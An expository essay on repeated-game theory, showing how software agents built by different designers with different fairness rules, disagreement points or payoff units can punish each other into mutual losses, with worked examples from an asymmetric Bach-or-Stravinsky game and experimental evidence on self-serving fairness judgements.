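# When independently designed agents enforce different cooperative outcomes in repeated games

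## Repeated games, cooperative targets and punishment

In a repeated game, the same players play many times and remember what happened in earlier rounds. Economists and political scientists use such games to model long relationships, such as those between firms that share a market or states that share a treaty. Repetition lets selfish players cooperate, because a player who breaks an arrangement today can expect the other to retaliate tomorrow. But the threat of retaliation can sustain many different arrangements, which divide the benefits differently.

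Software agents that act for different owners may have no chance to agree on an arrangement beforehand. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, describe two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without consulting the other. Each *designer* (here a company; much of the literature uses "principal") may give its agent a sensible idea of a fair outcome and a way to punish a partner that departs from it. If the two ideas differ, each agent may punish the other for behavior the other considers fair, and both may end up worse off than they would have been under either idea.

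### The running game

A game with two actions per player is enough to produce the problem. Two people will each go to a concert of Bach (B) or of Stravinsky (S), and they choose at the same moment. They get something out of the evening only if they meet. Player 1's payoff stands first in each cell:

| | Player 2 plays B | Player 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

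This is the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky that Stastny and colleagues use. In their symmetric version, the players get (3,2) at one meeting and (2,3) at the other, so tossing a fair coin that both can see looks like the obvious compromise. With the payoffs above, moving from Stravinsky to Bach gives player 1 two more units and player 2 one fewer, so a fair coin is no longer the obvious choice.

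The game also differs from the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a cooperation problem, in which a player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. In this game, neither player gains by missing the other, because both want to meet and disagree only about where.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A single round of the running game has three equilibria: both play B, both play S, or both randomise, with player 1 playing B with probability 2/3 and player 2 playing B with probability 1/3. In the random equilibrium, the players choose different actions more often than not, and their average payoffs are only 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

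### Averages, schedules and feasible payoffs

Now suppose the two players repeat this game forever. The simplest way to score an endless stream of payoffs is the long-run average, which is the limit of a player's average payoff over the first T rounds as T grows. No finite run of bad rounds affects it. The other common measure is discounting, which multiplies the payoff of each later round by another factor of γ, a number below 1. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, point out that for artificial agents the natural interpretation of γ is the probability that the game continues for another round. When γ is close to 1, the two measures nearly agree, and the long-run average makes the arithmetic simpler.

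Players who vary their actions from round to round can reach average payoffs that no single round offers. If they alternate between the two concerts, player 1 averages (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and player 2 averages (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. (At γ = 0.96, with Bach first, player 1's discounted average is about 3.02.) If they meet at Bach in a share λ of the rounds and at Stravinsky in the rest, player 1 averages 2 + 2λ and player 2 averages 2 − λ. Rounds in which they go to different concerts lower both averages towards zero. The averages they can reach in these ways, called the *feasible* payoffs, fill a triangle with corners at (0,0), (2,2) and (4,1). The players can produce any mixture of outcomes by counting rounds, without a coin or a contract.

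Some of these payoff pairs are not *Pareto optimal*. A pair is Pareto optimal if no other feasible pair gives one player more without giving the other less. In the running game, the Pareto-optimal pairs form the edge of the triangle between (2,2) and (4,1). This edge lies on the line x + 2y = 6, where x is player 1's average payoff and y is player 2's.

In such a game, an agent's *target* is a pair of long-run averages together with the round-by-round schedule of play that produces them. An *enforcing agent* plays its part of that schedule and punishes departures from it.

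### How punishment holds a target in place

How much can one player hurt the other? The *minimax value* is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold a player who responds as well as possible. Suppose player 2 sets out to hold player 1 down and plays B with probability q. Player 1 earns 4q by playing B and 2(1 − q) by playing S, and takes whichever is larger. Player 2 does the most damage by making the two equal:

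4q = 2(1 − q), so q = 1/3, and player 1 gets 4/3 either way.

Any other q lets player 1 get more than 4/3. At q = 1/2, for example, player 1 gets 2 by playing B. If player 1 plays B with probability p, player 2 gets p from B and 2(1 − p) from S. These payoffs are equal at p = 2/3, which holds player 2 to 2/3. The minimax values of the running game are therefore 4/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2.

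The punisher has to randomise to push payoffs this low. If player 2 had to repeat a single action, the harshest choice would be S every round, and player 1 could also play S and get 2. Under the same restriction, player 1 could hold player 2's payoff no lower than 1.

*Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013) gives a version of the *folk theorem* for long-run average payoffs: any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its minimax value is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

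The proof constructs an equilibrium for any such pair. Because the pair is feasible, some schedule of play produces it, and both players follow that schedule. If either player departs from it, the other switches permanently to the mixture that holds the departing player to its minimax value. The departing player may gain in the round of the departure, but one round does not affect an average over infinitely many rounds. From then on it averages at most its minimax value, which is no more than the schedule gave it. Neither player can therefore gain by departing, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

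With discounting, the players also have to be patient enough. Burkov and Chaib-draa work through a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 3. If a player's partner responds to the first defection by defecting forever, a player who defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. With discount factor γ, that is a discounted average of 3(1 − γ), compared with 2 from cooperating. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when γ is 1/3 or more.

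Punishing a breach can hurt the punisher too, so the injured player may have no reason to do it once the breach has happened. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium avoids this problem by requiring that every player still wants to follow its strategy after any history of play, including breaches. If players care about long-run averages, they can punish for just enough rounds to wipe out the gain from departing, then return to the schedule. The punisher's losses are then finite and vanish in the average. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, proved the corresponding result for two sufficiently patient players who discount. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025), by Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, requires the same strategies to remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high level of patience. A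 folk theorem still holds under this requirement when players see each other's actions perfectly, with a suitably adjusted minimax value. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer who knows that the players are very patient but not exactly how patient.

Andersen and Conitzer stress that punishment need only make the departing player regret the departure, so it doesn't have to be as harsh as possible. Under the alternating schedule, which has payoffs (3,1.5), player 2 can deter departures by threatening to play S for ever, which would leave player 1 with a payoff of 2. Player 1 can likewise threaten to play B for ever, which would leave player 2 with 1.

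In the running game, the alternating schedule is an equilibrium without any threat of punishment, because a player who departs from it loses even if the partner never retaliates. If player 1 plays B in every round while player 2 keeps alternating, player 1 gets 4 and 0 by turns, an average of 2 instead of the schedule's 3. The threat matters against a partner who holds out. Player 1 might insist on Bach in the hope that player 2 will eventually adapt, after which player 1 would collect 4 a round. If player 2 instead responds with its minimax mixture, player 1 averages 4/3 for as long as it insists. A designer who worries about stubborn partners therefore has a reason to build in the punishment even where the equilibrium does not require it.

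*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) describes a simple enforcing agent called Godfather. It looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their minimax values, and starts by playing its half of the pair. It plays that half again whenever the partner has just played the other half. Otherwise, it plays a strategy that holds the partner to its minimax value. In the running game, both BB and SS would qualify as Godfather's pair.

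Littman and Stone tested Godfather against agents that used Q-learning, a method of learning the value of each action by trial and error. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Two learners that could remember their own last action averaged about 1.2 against each other. Godfather averaged 2.95 against one of these learners, close to full cooperation. Against a learner without this memory, it averaged only 1.38, because that learner could not connect the punishment with its previous action.

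### Many equilibria and no choice among them

The folk theorem shows that selfish players can cooperate, but it is much less useful to a designer who has to pick a target. Burkov and Chaib-draa sum up the folk theorems with the remark that for patient players "everything is possible". In the running game, the payoffs that the theorem covers fill a region with five corners: (4/3, 2/3), (8/3, 2/3), (4,1), (2,2) and (4/3, 4/3). This region contains every Pareto-optimal pair, but also many absurd ones. For example, two players could meet at Bach, then meet at Stravinsky, then deliberately miss each other, and repeat this forever. They would average (2,1), which gives each player more than their minimax value, so the threat of punishment can sustain even this pattern.

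Stastny and colleagues call an enforceable arrangement a *norm*. It consists of prescribed behaviour, a test for departures from it, and a punishment for them. In the running game, always meeting at Bach is one norm and always meeting at Stravinsky is another. The folk theorem guarantees that workable norms exist, but something else has to select one.

### Four bargaining rules and their targets

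A *bargaining rule* usually picks the cooperative target. It takes the feasible payoffs and a *disagreement point*, the payoffs that the players are assumed to get if they fail to agree, and selects one outcome. Often the rule maximises a *welfare function*, a formula that scores pairs of payoffs. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, lists four welfare functions that recur in the literature. In the table, d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs, and M₁ and M₂ are the highest average payoffs that each player could get. The targets are calculated for a disagreement point of (0,0), which is what the players get if they never coordinate.

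| Rule | What it picks | Target | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest x + y | (4, 1) | Bach every round |
| Nash | the largest (x − d₁)(y − d₂) | (3, 1.5) | Bach and Stravinsky by turns |
| Egalitarian | the largest min(x − d₁, y − d₂) | (2, 2) | Stravinsky every round |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the Pareto-optimal pair with (x − d₁)/(y − d₂) = (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5) | Bach and Stravinsky by turns |

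All four targets lie on the Pareto-optimal edge, where playing Bach in a share λ of rounds gives average payoffs of (2 + 2λ, 2 − λ). We therefore only need to find λ for each target.

The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the payoffs, 4 + λ. This sum grows with every additional Bach round, so the maximum is 5, at λ = 1. The rule does not depend on how the total is divided, and player 2 gets 1, the lowest payoff player 2 receives anywhere on the edge.

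The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains. On this edge, player 2 gains less than player 1 except at λ = 0, where their gains are equal. Player 2's payoff falls as λ rises, so the maximum is at λ = 0, where each player gets 2. Compared with the utilitarian target, player 1 gets two units less and player 2 gets one more.

The Nash rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains. The product is (2 + 2λ)(2 − λ) = 4 + 2λ − 2λ². It equals 4 at both ends of the edge and peaks at λ = 1/2, where it is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. At that point, half the rounds go to Bach and half to Stravinsky.

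Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule makes the players' gains proportional to the most each could get. Player 1 could get at most 4 and player 2 at most 2, so player 1 should gain twice as much as player 2. Putting x = 2y into x + 2y = 6 gives y = 1.5 and x = 3. The Nash target is the same here only because of the particular payoffs. Dividing player 1's payoffs by 4 and player 2's by 2 makes the two meetings worth (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1), which is a symmetric game. Neither rule depends on the units of each player's payoffs, so both select the midpoint.

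Rules like these do exclude some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues imagine a game in which the two ways of meeting give payoffs of (15,10) and (1,11). Both are Pareto optimal, but no welfare function that treats the players impartially would rank the second higher, because its total is lower and player 1 is much worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four rules pick mutual cooperation. This may partly explain why researchers who tested their learning agents mainly on games of that type did not run into the problem. In the running game, the rules still pick three different targets, each based on a respectable principle, and the folk theorem applies to all of them.

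### From a rule to a strategy

A designer who has chosen a rule still needs a program that plays the game. For two players, the proof of the folk theorem nearly provides one. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the proof into an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the game's size. It outputs a pair of strategies that finite-state machines can carry out. For the running example, if the designer chooses the Nash rule, the construction works as follows.

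1. **Compute the minimax values.** The algorithm looks at one player's payoffs at a time and treats the partner as an adversary who wants to make them small. This gives two zero-sum games, which linear programming solves. The results are the values 4/3 and 2/3 and the mixtures that enforce them: player 1 punishes by playing B with probability 2/3, player 2 by playing B with probability 1/3.
2. **Choose a target.** Any feasible pair above the minimax values will do for the equilibrium. The Nash rule gives (3, 1.5).
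3. **Build a schedule.** The target is an equal mixture of (4,1) and (2,2), so the players meet at Bach in odd rounds and at Stravinsky in even ones.
4. **Attach the punishment.** Each agent compares what the partner did with what the schedule required. After a departure, it switches to its mixture from the first step.

The choice of fairness rule affects only the second step. If the designer replaces the Nash rule with the egalitarian one and keeps the disagreement point at (0,0), the schedule becomes S in every round, but the minimax values and punishing mixtures do not change.

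Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended the method to games in which every round is itself a sequence of moves, such as two players crossing a grid towards their goals. They aim at the egalitarian outcome. Their algorithm first finds the best outcome for each player. If one player gains less than the other even in its own best outcome, that outcome is the target. Otherwise the algorithm searches between these two outcomes for a mixture that puts both players equally far above the disagreement point. If the game offers no worthwhile mutual gain, the agents play defensively. Munoz de Cote and Littman briefly note that other targets, such as Nash's, are also defensible. They use the minimax values as the disagreement point. In the running game, that change leaves the Nash target at (3, 1.5) but moves the egalitarian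 target away from (2, 2), so two designers who both choose the egalitarian rule can still arrive at different targets if they use different disagreement points.

Agents can do much the same without knowing the payoffs in advance. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) presents an algorithm that lets two agents learn the egalitarian outcome from noisy payoffs as they play. Their total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The paper leaves open whether agents can learn the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes this way.

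*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that finding even one equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players is as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient method. Part of the difficulty is that computing how badly two players can jointly punish a third is intractable in general. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) replied that the problem becomes tractable if the players are computers with limited running time and a memory, and if public-key encryption is secure. With only two players, the computation is easy, and a competent designer should get it right.

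But the algorithm returns two strategies, one for each player, and they form an equilibrium only as a pair. A designer deploys just one of them. The other player's designer may have followed the same four steps just as carefully but used a different rule in the second. What happens when an agent that expects the players to alternate between Bach and Stravinsky, and punishes anything else, meets one that expects Stravinsky every time?

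## Why two careful designers compute different targets

Besides a bargaining rule, a designer has to supply a disagreement point, units for the two players' payoffs, an estimate of what the partner gets from each outcome, and a schedule. Two designers who agree on all but one of these can still build agents with different targets.

In the running game, the targets differ only in λ, the share of rounds played at Bach. With a disagreement point of (0,0), the egalitarian rule sets λ to 0, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules set it to 1/2, and the utilitarian rule sets it to 1.

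### The axioms behind each rule

Economists usually defend a bargaining rule by its *axioms*, general conditions that a sensible rule ought to meet. Besides Pareto optimality, four come up most often:

- *Impartiality*: if the players swap places, their payoffs swap too, and nothing else changes.
- *Scale invariance*: measuring one player's payoffs in different units does not change the chosen outcome.
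- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing outcomes that the rule did not choose does not change its choice.
- *Resource monotonicity*: if some outcome improves and none gets worse, neither player ends up with less.

| | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | no | yes | no | yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | yes | no |
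| Resource monotonicity | no | no | only if it insists on equal gains | only in a weaker form |

Stastny and colleagues give a similar table, but they list the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules as resource monotonic without qualification. Small changes to the running game show why both entries need one.

Pareto optimality, impartiality and scale invariance together determine the target in the original game. A change of units makes the game symmetric, and an impartial rule must then give the players equal payoffs. The only Pareto-optimal way to do that is to split the rounds evenly. By scale invariance, the rule must choose the same schedule for the original payoffs, where it gives (3, 1.5). The egalitarian and utilitarian rules reach other targets because they compare player 1's units with player 2's. The usual defence of scale invariance, as Stastny and colleagues explain, is that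 nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. The utilitarian rule requires such comparisons to be meaningful.

Now suppose the Bach hall closes one evening in four, so player 1 can average at most 3.5. The players can still split their evenings evenly, and the Nash rule still selects (3, 1.5). But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's ratio falls from 4:2 to 3.5:2, which moves its target to (2.8, 1.6), even though the closure removed only outcomes the rule had not chosen.

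Suppose instead that the hall stays open and player 1 comes to enjoy Bach more, so that meeting there gives payoffs of (6,1). No outcome has become worse for either player. Yet the Nash target moves to (5, 1.25), which lowers player 2's payoff by a quarter of a unit, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky target moves to about (4.29, 1.43), where player 2 also loses a little. The utilitarian target is now (6,1) and the egalitarian one is still (2,2), so the four rules select four different outcomes. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does guarantee that an improvement never hurts one player if it leaves the other's best possible payoff unchanged. Here player 2's best is still 2, so the guarantee applies to player 1, who gains.

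The utilitarian rule can produce larger losses. If player 2's payoff from Stravinsky rises from 2 to 3.5 in the original game, the utilitarian target changes from (4,1) to (2,3.5), and player 1 loses half its payoff.

Even under the egalitarian rule, raising one player's payoff from an outcome can leave the other player worse off. If meeting at Stravinsky were worth only (2, 0.9), both players would prefer Bach, and maximising the smaller gain would select (4,1). Raising player 2's payoff from Stravinsky to 2 would then move the target to (2,2), reducing player 1's payoff from 4 to 2. A stricter version of the rule, which requires exactly equal gains, never has this effect. But before the improvement it would have left both players with nothing, because (0,0) was the only equal pair of payoffs they could reach.

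No rule can satisfy all the axioms, because Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies Pareto optimality and the first three axioms in the table, and it fails the fourth. Nash proved that it is the only one, assuming the players can mix outcomes freely, which they can do by varying their play across rounds.

A designer therefore has to give up at least one desirable property, and I think a reasonable colleague could dispute any choice. Without resource monotonicity, player 2 may have a reason to prevent an improvement that need not harm either player. Without scale invariance, someone has to decide how much a unit of player 1's payoff is worth in player 2's units. Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, an outcome that neither player expects to use can change the division. Experiments do not settle the choice either, since Stastny and colleagues, in their working draft, describe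 the evidence on which welfare functions people prefer as inconclusive.

### The disagreement point

Suppose both designers choose the egalitarian rule. One measures gains from (0,0), because that is what the players get if they never meet. The other measures them from the minimax values, 4/3 and 2/3, because that is what the players average if each uses its punishing mixture against the other. For this second designer, equal gains on the Pareto-optimal edge require

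x − 4/3 = y − 2/3 and x + 2y = 6, so x = 22/9 ≈ 2.44 and y = 16/9 ≈ 1.78.

Each player then gains 10/9, and λ is 2/9. The first designer's agent expects Stravinsky in every round, while the second's expects Bach in two of every nine rounds. Player 1 has the higher minimax value, so equal gains over the minimax values leave player 1 ahead.

A third designer might assume that a punishing agent repeats a single action, which puts the disagreement point at (2,1). The egalitarian target is then about (2.67, 1.67), with Bach in one round in three.

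The Nash target stays at (3, 1.5) for all three disagreement points only because each point gives player 1 exactly twice as much as player 2, or gives both nothing. In the rescaled, symmetric version of the game, each of these points gives both players the same payoff. Other points move the target. Suppose one designer thinks player 2 would find other company worth 0.5 an evening if cooperation failed, while player 1 would get nothing. With the disagreement point at (0, 0.5), the Nash product is (2 + 2λ)(1.5 − λ), which peaks at λ = 1/4 and gives (2.5, 1.75). If the other company were worth 1, the Nash target would be Stravinsky every time.

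Every rule except the utilitarian one needs a disagreement point, so the designer has to predict what would happen if cooperation failed. That outcome depends partly on how the two agents punish, which the designers themselves decide.

### Units and estimates of the partner's payoffs

If an agent acts alone, doubling all its rewards doesn't change its best strategy, so engineers can choose whatever units are convenient. That choice becomes a problem when a bargaining rule compares the agent's rewards with another agent's.

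If a designer doubles the numbers used for player 2's payoffs, the two meetings are worth (4,2) and (2,4). The egalitarian rule now splits the evenings evenly, which gives each player 3 in the new units. In the original units that is (3, 1.5), the Nash target. Player 2's real payoff falls by half a unit because the larger numbers make player 2 look better off and so less in need of favourable treatment. The utilitarian rule no longer selects a single target, since the payoffs add up to 6 everywhere on the edge.

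If the designer multiplies player 2's original payoffs by 4 instead, meeting at Bach is worth (4,4) and meeting at Stravinsky is worth (2,8). The egalitarian rule now always selects Bach and the utilitarian rule always selects Stravinsky, so the two rules have exchanged targets. Two designers could argue about equality and total welfare without noticing that most of their disagreement came from the units. If both payoffs are sums of money, the designers have a common unit, though they may still doubt that a dollar matters equally to both owners.

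Designers can also be wrong about the partner's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues assume that each agent knows the other's payoffs exactly, and list this as a limitation. Suppose player 1's designer uses the Nash rule with a disagreement point of (0,0). With the correct payoffs, the target is Bach in half the rounds. If the designer believes that player 2 gets 1.2 from Bach instead of 1, the product becomes (2 + 2λ)(2 − 0.8λ), which peaks at λ = 3/4, so the agent expects Bach in three rounds out of four. If the estimate reaches 4/3, an error of a third of a unit, the agent expects Bach every time.

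The other rules are sensitive to different errors. Overestimating player 2's payoff from Bach in this way leaves the egalitarian target at (2,2), but overestimating player 2's payoff from Stravinsky as 2.5 moves the target to one Bach round in seven. Neither error changes the utilitarian target. It changes only when the designer believes player 2 gets more than 3 from Stravinsky, and then it jumps from one end of the edge to the other.

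Asking the partner about their payoffs is not a reliable remedy, because the partner can gain by lying. If player 2 claims to get nothing from Bach, the Nash product becomes (2 + 2λ)(2 − 2λ), which is largest at λ = 0. The players then always meet at Stravinsky, and player 2's true payoff rises from 1.5 to 2. Stastny and colleagues cite this general obstacle to honest disclosure, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz analysed in 1972. Even if everyone reports payoffs truthfully, designers can have different prior beliefs about the world in which the agents will play.

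### The schedule

Suppose the designers have settled all of this and both aim for (3, 1.5). One agent plays Bach in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. They make different choices in every round and average (0, 0), even though their targets have identical payoffs.

Less obvious mismatches reduce payoffs by less. If one agent follows the pattern B, S, B, S and the other follows B, B, S, S, they coordinate only in the first and last rounds of every four and average (1.5, 0.75), half of what both designers intended. Targets with uneven shares leave even more room for error. For example, there are 36 ways to place two Bach rounds in a block of nine.

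When agents care only about the long-run average, neither loses anything by adopting the other's timing. With discounting, each slightly prefers to start with its own favorite. At γ = 0.96, player 1's discounted average is about 3.02 if Bach comes first and 2.98 if Stravinsky does, and player 2 has the opposite preference. This difference is tiny compared with what both lose when their choices don't match. A convention such as "Bach first" would solve the problem if both designers knew about it. Stastny and colleagues found a mild loss when they paired separately trained agents that shared a welfare function, but a much larger one when the welfare functions differed.

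### Three kinds of coordination problem

Stastny and colleagues classify games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria by whether the players disagree about which one to choose. In a *pure coordination problem*, the players have no such disagreement. For example, in one version of the concert game, both players get 1 wherever they meet. They can still miss each other, but once they find a way to coordinate, neither has a reason to resist it. Choosing the order of an agreed long-run schedule is also a pure coordination problem.

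In a *bargaining problem*, the players rank the equilibria differently. The problem is *symmetric* if, whenever the players can reach the payoffs (a,b), they can also reach (b,a). In the symmetric concert game, with payoffs of (3,2) and (2,3), a shared fair coin gives each player an average of 2.5. This maximises the smaller payoff and the product of the payoffs, and it matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky proportions. It also maximises the total, which is 5 at either concert. More generally, the fair coin is optimal under every impartial welfare function in a symmetric game.

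The players need the coin or some substitute for it. Stastny and colleagues also point out that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, which could serve as a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both players without any discussion. In a single round of this game, however, the only such equilibrium has each player choosing their favourite concert with probability 3/5, so they often go to different concerts and average 1.2 each. In the repeated game, they can alternate instead if they can agree who goes first.

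In an asymmetric bargaining problem, impartiality no longer determines a single answer. A fair coin in the running game gives (3, 1.5), which is the Nash target, but a utilitarian can object that the total is too low, and an egalitarian can object that player 2 gets too little. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, where the designers follow different but reasonable principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

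Designers can also disagree about which of the two kinds of bargaining problem they face. One who accepts scale invariance will treat the running game as a symmetric game in awkward units and see alternating evenly as the obvious answer, while one who thinks the units are comparable will see a real asymmetry. If Bach is instead worth (6,1), no change of units makes the game symmetric, and even the two scale-invariant rules disagree.

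### Self-serving judgements of fairness

Besides differing by accident or on principle, designers may differ because each works for one of the players. In the running game, player 1 gets twice as much under the utilitarian rule as under the egalitarian one. If designers tend to find the rule that favours their own player more convincing, their targets will differ more often than they would by chance.

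An experiment by Messick and Sentis in 1979 comes close to testing this. They told people that one person had worked for 7 hours and earned $25, and asked what someone who had worked for 10 hours should get. Equal pay would be $25, and equal hourly pay would be about $35.71. People who imagined working the 10 hours themselves suggested $35.24 on average, while those who imagined the other person working them suggested $30.29. Both groups gave some weight to hours worked, but the group that benefited from it gave it more.

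Later experiments connected such judgements with failed negotiations. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators who failed to settle faced a strike that was costly to both sides, and their judgements of a fair outcome tended to favour their own side. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used a more detailed case, in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each participant guesses what a judge awarded, with a reward for accuracy, and states what settlement would be fair. The pair then has 30 minutes to settle, exchanging sealed offers every five minutes, and each side pays $5,000 in legal fees for every period without agreement. If they never agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

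The participants were 98 MBA students in 49 pairs. The plaintiff's guess of the award exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled, compared with $41,800 in the 10 that did not. Before negotiating, students in about half the pairs had listed the weaknesses in their own case. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two guesses was $4,676 in the pairs that had listed weaknesses and $21,783 in the rest.

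A gap between the two sides' guesses might accompany a failure to settle without causing it. An earlier experiment, published in 1995, tested this by varying when people learned their role. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Some participants knew their side before they read the testimony. Others read it, guessed the award and judged what was fair before learning their side. If people read evidence with their own interests in mind, the first group should disagree more and settle less often, and the experimenters reported that it did.

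Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role early again reduced settlements, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. Their Bayesian analysis shifted most of the weight to the hypothesis of no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. They also found that participants' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole effect on settlement.

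For designers, the judgement of fairness matters more than the guess about a judge, and it seems to be harder to correct. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave the same accident case to 468 law students, with the sums raised by half, and asked them to act as lawyers for one side. They separated the two questions more sharply than the earlier studies had:

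| Average gap, plaintiff's lawyers minus defendant's | Without listing weaknesses | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses removed the bias from predictions but barely changed the judgements of fairness. Relative to the spread of the answers, the fairness bias was about as strong as in a 1993 experiment with the same case. These students acted for a client, as a designer acts for an owner, and the dispute was not their own.

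Bias can also affect the inputs to a fairness judgement. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study that asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. The study found self-serving judgements here too, though Autor cautions that negotiators may have answered strategically. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, points to strong evidence that people judge fairness in their own favour when the two sides have unequal outside options. In the running game, an outside option enters through the disagreement point, so a designer could favour one player when setting that point and still apply an impartial rule.

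None of these participants chose a formal bargaining rule, and a payoff table leaves less to interpretation than 27 pages of testimony. But designers still have to choose a rule, a disagreement point and units, which leaves plenty of room for self-serving judgments. Professional experience may not help much, since *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) concludes from studies of litigation that the bias generally survives it. Babcock and colleagues also found that telling negotiators about the bias changed neither the bias nor the settlement rate. The negotiators expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune.

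## What happens when two enforcing agents meet

Suppose player 1's designer uses the Nash rule and player 2's designer uses the egalitarian rule, both with the correct payoffs and a disagreement point of (0, 0). Player 1's agent expects both players to choose Bach in odd rounds and Stravinsky in even rounds, for average payoffs of (3, 1.5). Player 2's agent expects both to choose Stravinsky in every round, for average payoffs of (2, 2). Each agent is designed to punish departures from its own target, and neither knows the other's target.

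### The first few rounds

In round 1, player 1 plays B and player 2 plays S, so both get 0. Player 1's schedule required both players to play B, and player 2's required both to play S, so each player's agent records a violation by the other. If player 1's designer had put S first, the players would have coordinated in round 1, and the same mismatch and violations would have occurred in round 2.

Now suppose that each agent punishes for two rounds and then resumes its schedule where it left off. For simplicity, each punishes by repeating the single action that does the most damage, which is B for player 1 and S for player 2.

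| Round | Player 1 plays | Player 2 plays | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (schedule) | S (schedule) | 0, 0; both record a violation |
| 2 | B (punishment) | S (punishment) | 0, 0 |
| 3 | B (punishment) | S (punishment) | 0, 0 |
| 4 | S (schedule) | S (schedule) | 2, 2 |
| 5 | B (schedule) | S (schedule) | 0, 0; both record a violation |

Rounds 1 to 4 then repeat forever. Each player averages 0.5, although even the less favourable of the two targets would have given player 1 an average of 2 and player 2 an average of 1.5.

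Player 1 has followed the alternating schedule exactly and player 2 the Stravinsky schedule, so by each agent's own test, only the other departed. In the simplest construction in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, players ignore departures from the schedule when several players depart in the same round. That rule does not apply here because each agent finds only one departure.

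The punishments cause no further dispute. In the same paper's construction for two patient players, if either one deviates, both enter a phase in which each minimaxes the other. The minimax actions depend only on the game's payoffs, so agents with different targets still agree on what each should do in that phase. If their punishment phases are also the same length, they start and finish together.

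During this phase, player 1 cannot tell from player 2's moves that it is being punished, because player 2 plays S both when it cooperates and when it punishes. Player 2 can also misread player 1's punishment. After three rounds it has seen B, B, B, which is how an agent that demanded Bach every time, for a payoff of (4,1), would play. Player 1's agent wants Bach on only half the evenings, but its punishment makes it look much greedier.

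Only player 1's punishment lowers the payoffs in this example. If player 2's agent never punished, it would still play S in every round and the payoffs in the table would be the same.

### Two equilibria that do not combine

Each agent plays a strategy from a different equilibrium, so the two strategies together may not form an equilibrium. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) called a game *solvable* if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that a player can switch to its strategy from any other equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium. Every two-player zero-sum game has this property, so the designer of a poker or chess program does not need to know which equilibrium the opponent's designer chose.

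One of Nash's examples of an unsolvable game is similar to the running game. The players get (1,2) if they coordinate one way and (2,1) if they coordinate the other way. Each player has one action that risks a loss of 4 and another that risks a loss of 1. Nash remarked that in empirical tests, players tended towards the equilibrium that gives (1,2). He didn't explain why, but both players use the less risky action in that equilibrium, so they may have been avoiding the larger loss. Players in the running game can't choose between equilibria this way, because both get 0 whenever they fail to coordinate.

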